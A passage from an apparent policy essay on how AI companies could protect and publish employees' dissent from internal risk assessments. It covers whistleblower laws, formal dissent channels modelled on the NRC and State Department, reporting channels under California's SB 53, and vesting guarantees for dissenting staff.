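| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force, for listed companies | Partly | The company misled shareholders |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Yes | The company broke the law or posed a substantial and specific danger to the public |
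| EU whistleblower directive | Has covered the EU AI Act since August 2026 | Yes | The company broke the act's rules or defeated their purpose |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Apparently still pending | Yes | The company broke federal law or failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

None of these laws clearly covers Dana if she alleges only an honest mistake. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI might come closer. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The worker must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true but doesn't have to allege a breach of the law. It is unclear how much this would help an engineer in San Francisco.

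### Putting disagreement on the record

A company could give Dana a formal way to disagree without treating her as a whistleblower. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for its staff. An employee who disagrees with an official position on a technical matter can submit a "differing professional opinion". A panel, usually including someone the employee suggested, reviews it and makes a recommendation to a senior manager. The employee doesn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct, and can ask the agency to publish the case.

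An AI company could attach employees' dissenting opinions to its system cards and risk reports. Anthropic could also ask the 200 or more employees who see its complete risk report whether they agree with the finding, and publish the count. If 12 of 200 disagreed, and nine of them thought the estimate of automation was too low, readers would learn something useful even if none of the 12 gave a name or a reason. The company should also report how many people responded, so that a few committed activists don't seem to speak for everyone.

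An employee's dissent has to appear in the version of the assessment that outsiders read. In October 2002, the US State Department's intelligence bureau correctly disputed other agencies' claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Its dissent appeared in the classified assessment but not in the public version.

People may leak a formal dissent. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send objections to senior officials through a protected Dissent Channel. In 2017, about 1,000 of them signed a message opposing a ban on travelers from several mainly Muslim countries, and a draft reached the press. The White House press secretary said that the diplomats should accept the policy or leave. At an AI company, a leak could also reveal research secrets to competitors, so dissents would have to go through the same security review as the report itself. An outside assessor could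 check that the company hadn't used that review to remove criticism.

Publishing disagreements might also make people less candid. If every doubtful comment on a draft could become public, authors might show drafts to fewer colleagues, and reviewers might stop writing down half-formed objections. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* had a similar worry that companies could protect themselves against the law's ban on misleading statements by saying less about catastrophic risk. Companies can reduce this problem by keeping comments on drafts private and publishing only the dissents that employees formally submit on the final version.

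### Channels to the board and protection for shares

SB 53 requires a large developer to send monthly updates to an employee who makes an anonymous report, and to share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. A company could let all staff use the same reporting channel to dispute an automation estimate. Directors aren't usually qualified to settle a technical argument, so a small panel could first check the facts and report both positions to them.

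Anonymity would be imperfect. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify people who use the channel. If only six people have seen a test result, a complaint that mentions it narrows the author down to six. An employee might therefore prefer to speak to an embedded assessor, who could look for the same problem in the company's records without revealing who had suggested it. For this to work, employees' contracts should allow such conversations, and managers shouldn't be able to find out who took part.

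Protecting unvested shares would reduce the largest financial cost of dissent. A company could let an employee's shares keep vesting for a year if it dismissed her within 12 months of a formal dissent, unless an outside arbitrator found she had committed serious misconduct. If $1 million of her $3 million in unvested shares would have vested during that year, the guarantee would cut her possible loss to $2 million. If dissenting raised her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, the guarantee would lower her expected loss from $150,000 to $100,000.

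However, a guarantee worth $1 million gives employees a reason to complain tactically. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could file a dissent the week before. A company could exclude dissents filed after a written performance warning, but a manager who wanted to silence someone could then issue a warning first. The arbitrator would have to examine the timing of both sides' actions, which would be slow and expensive. Publishing a count of dissenting staff would cost far less and give nobody a payout to seek, so it would be a better first step.
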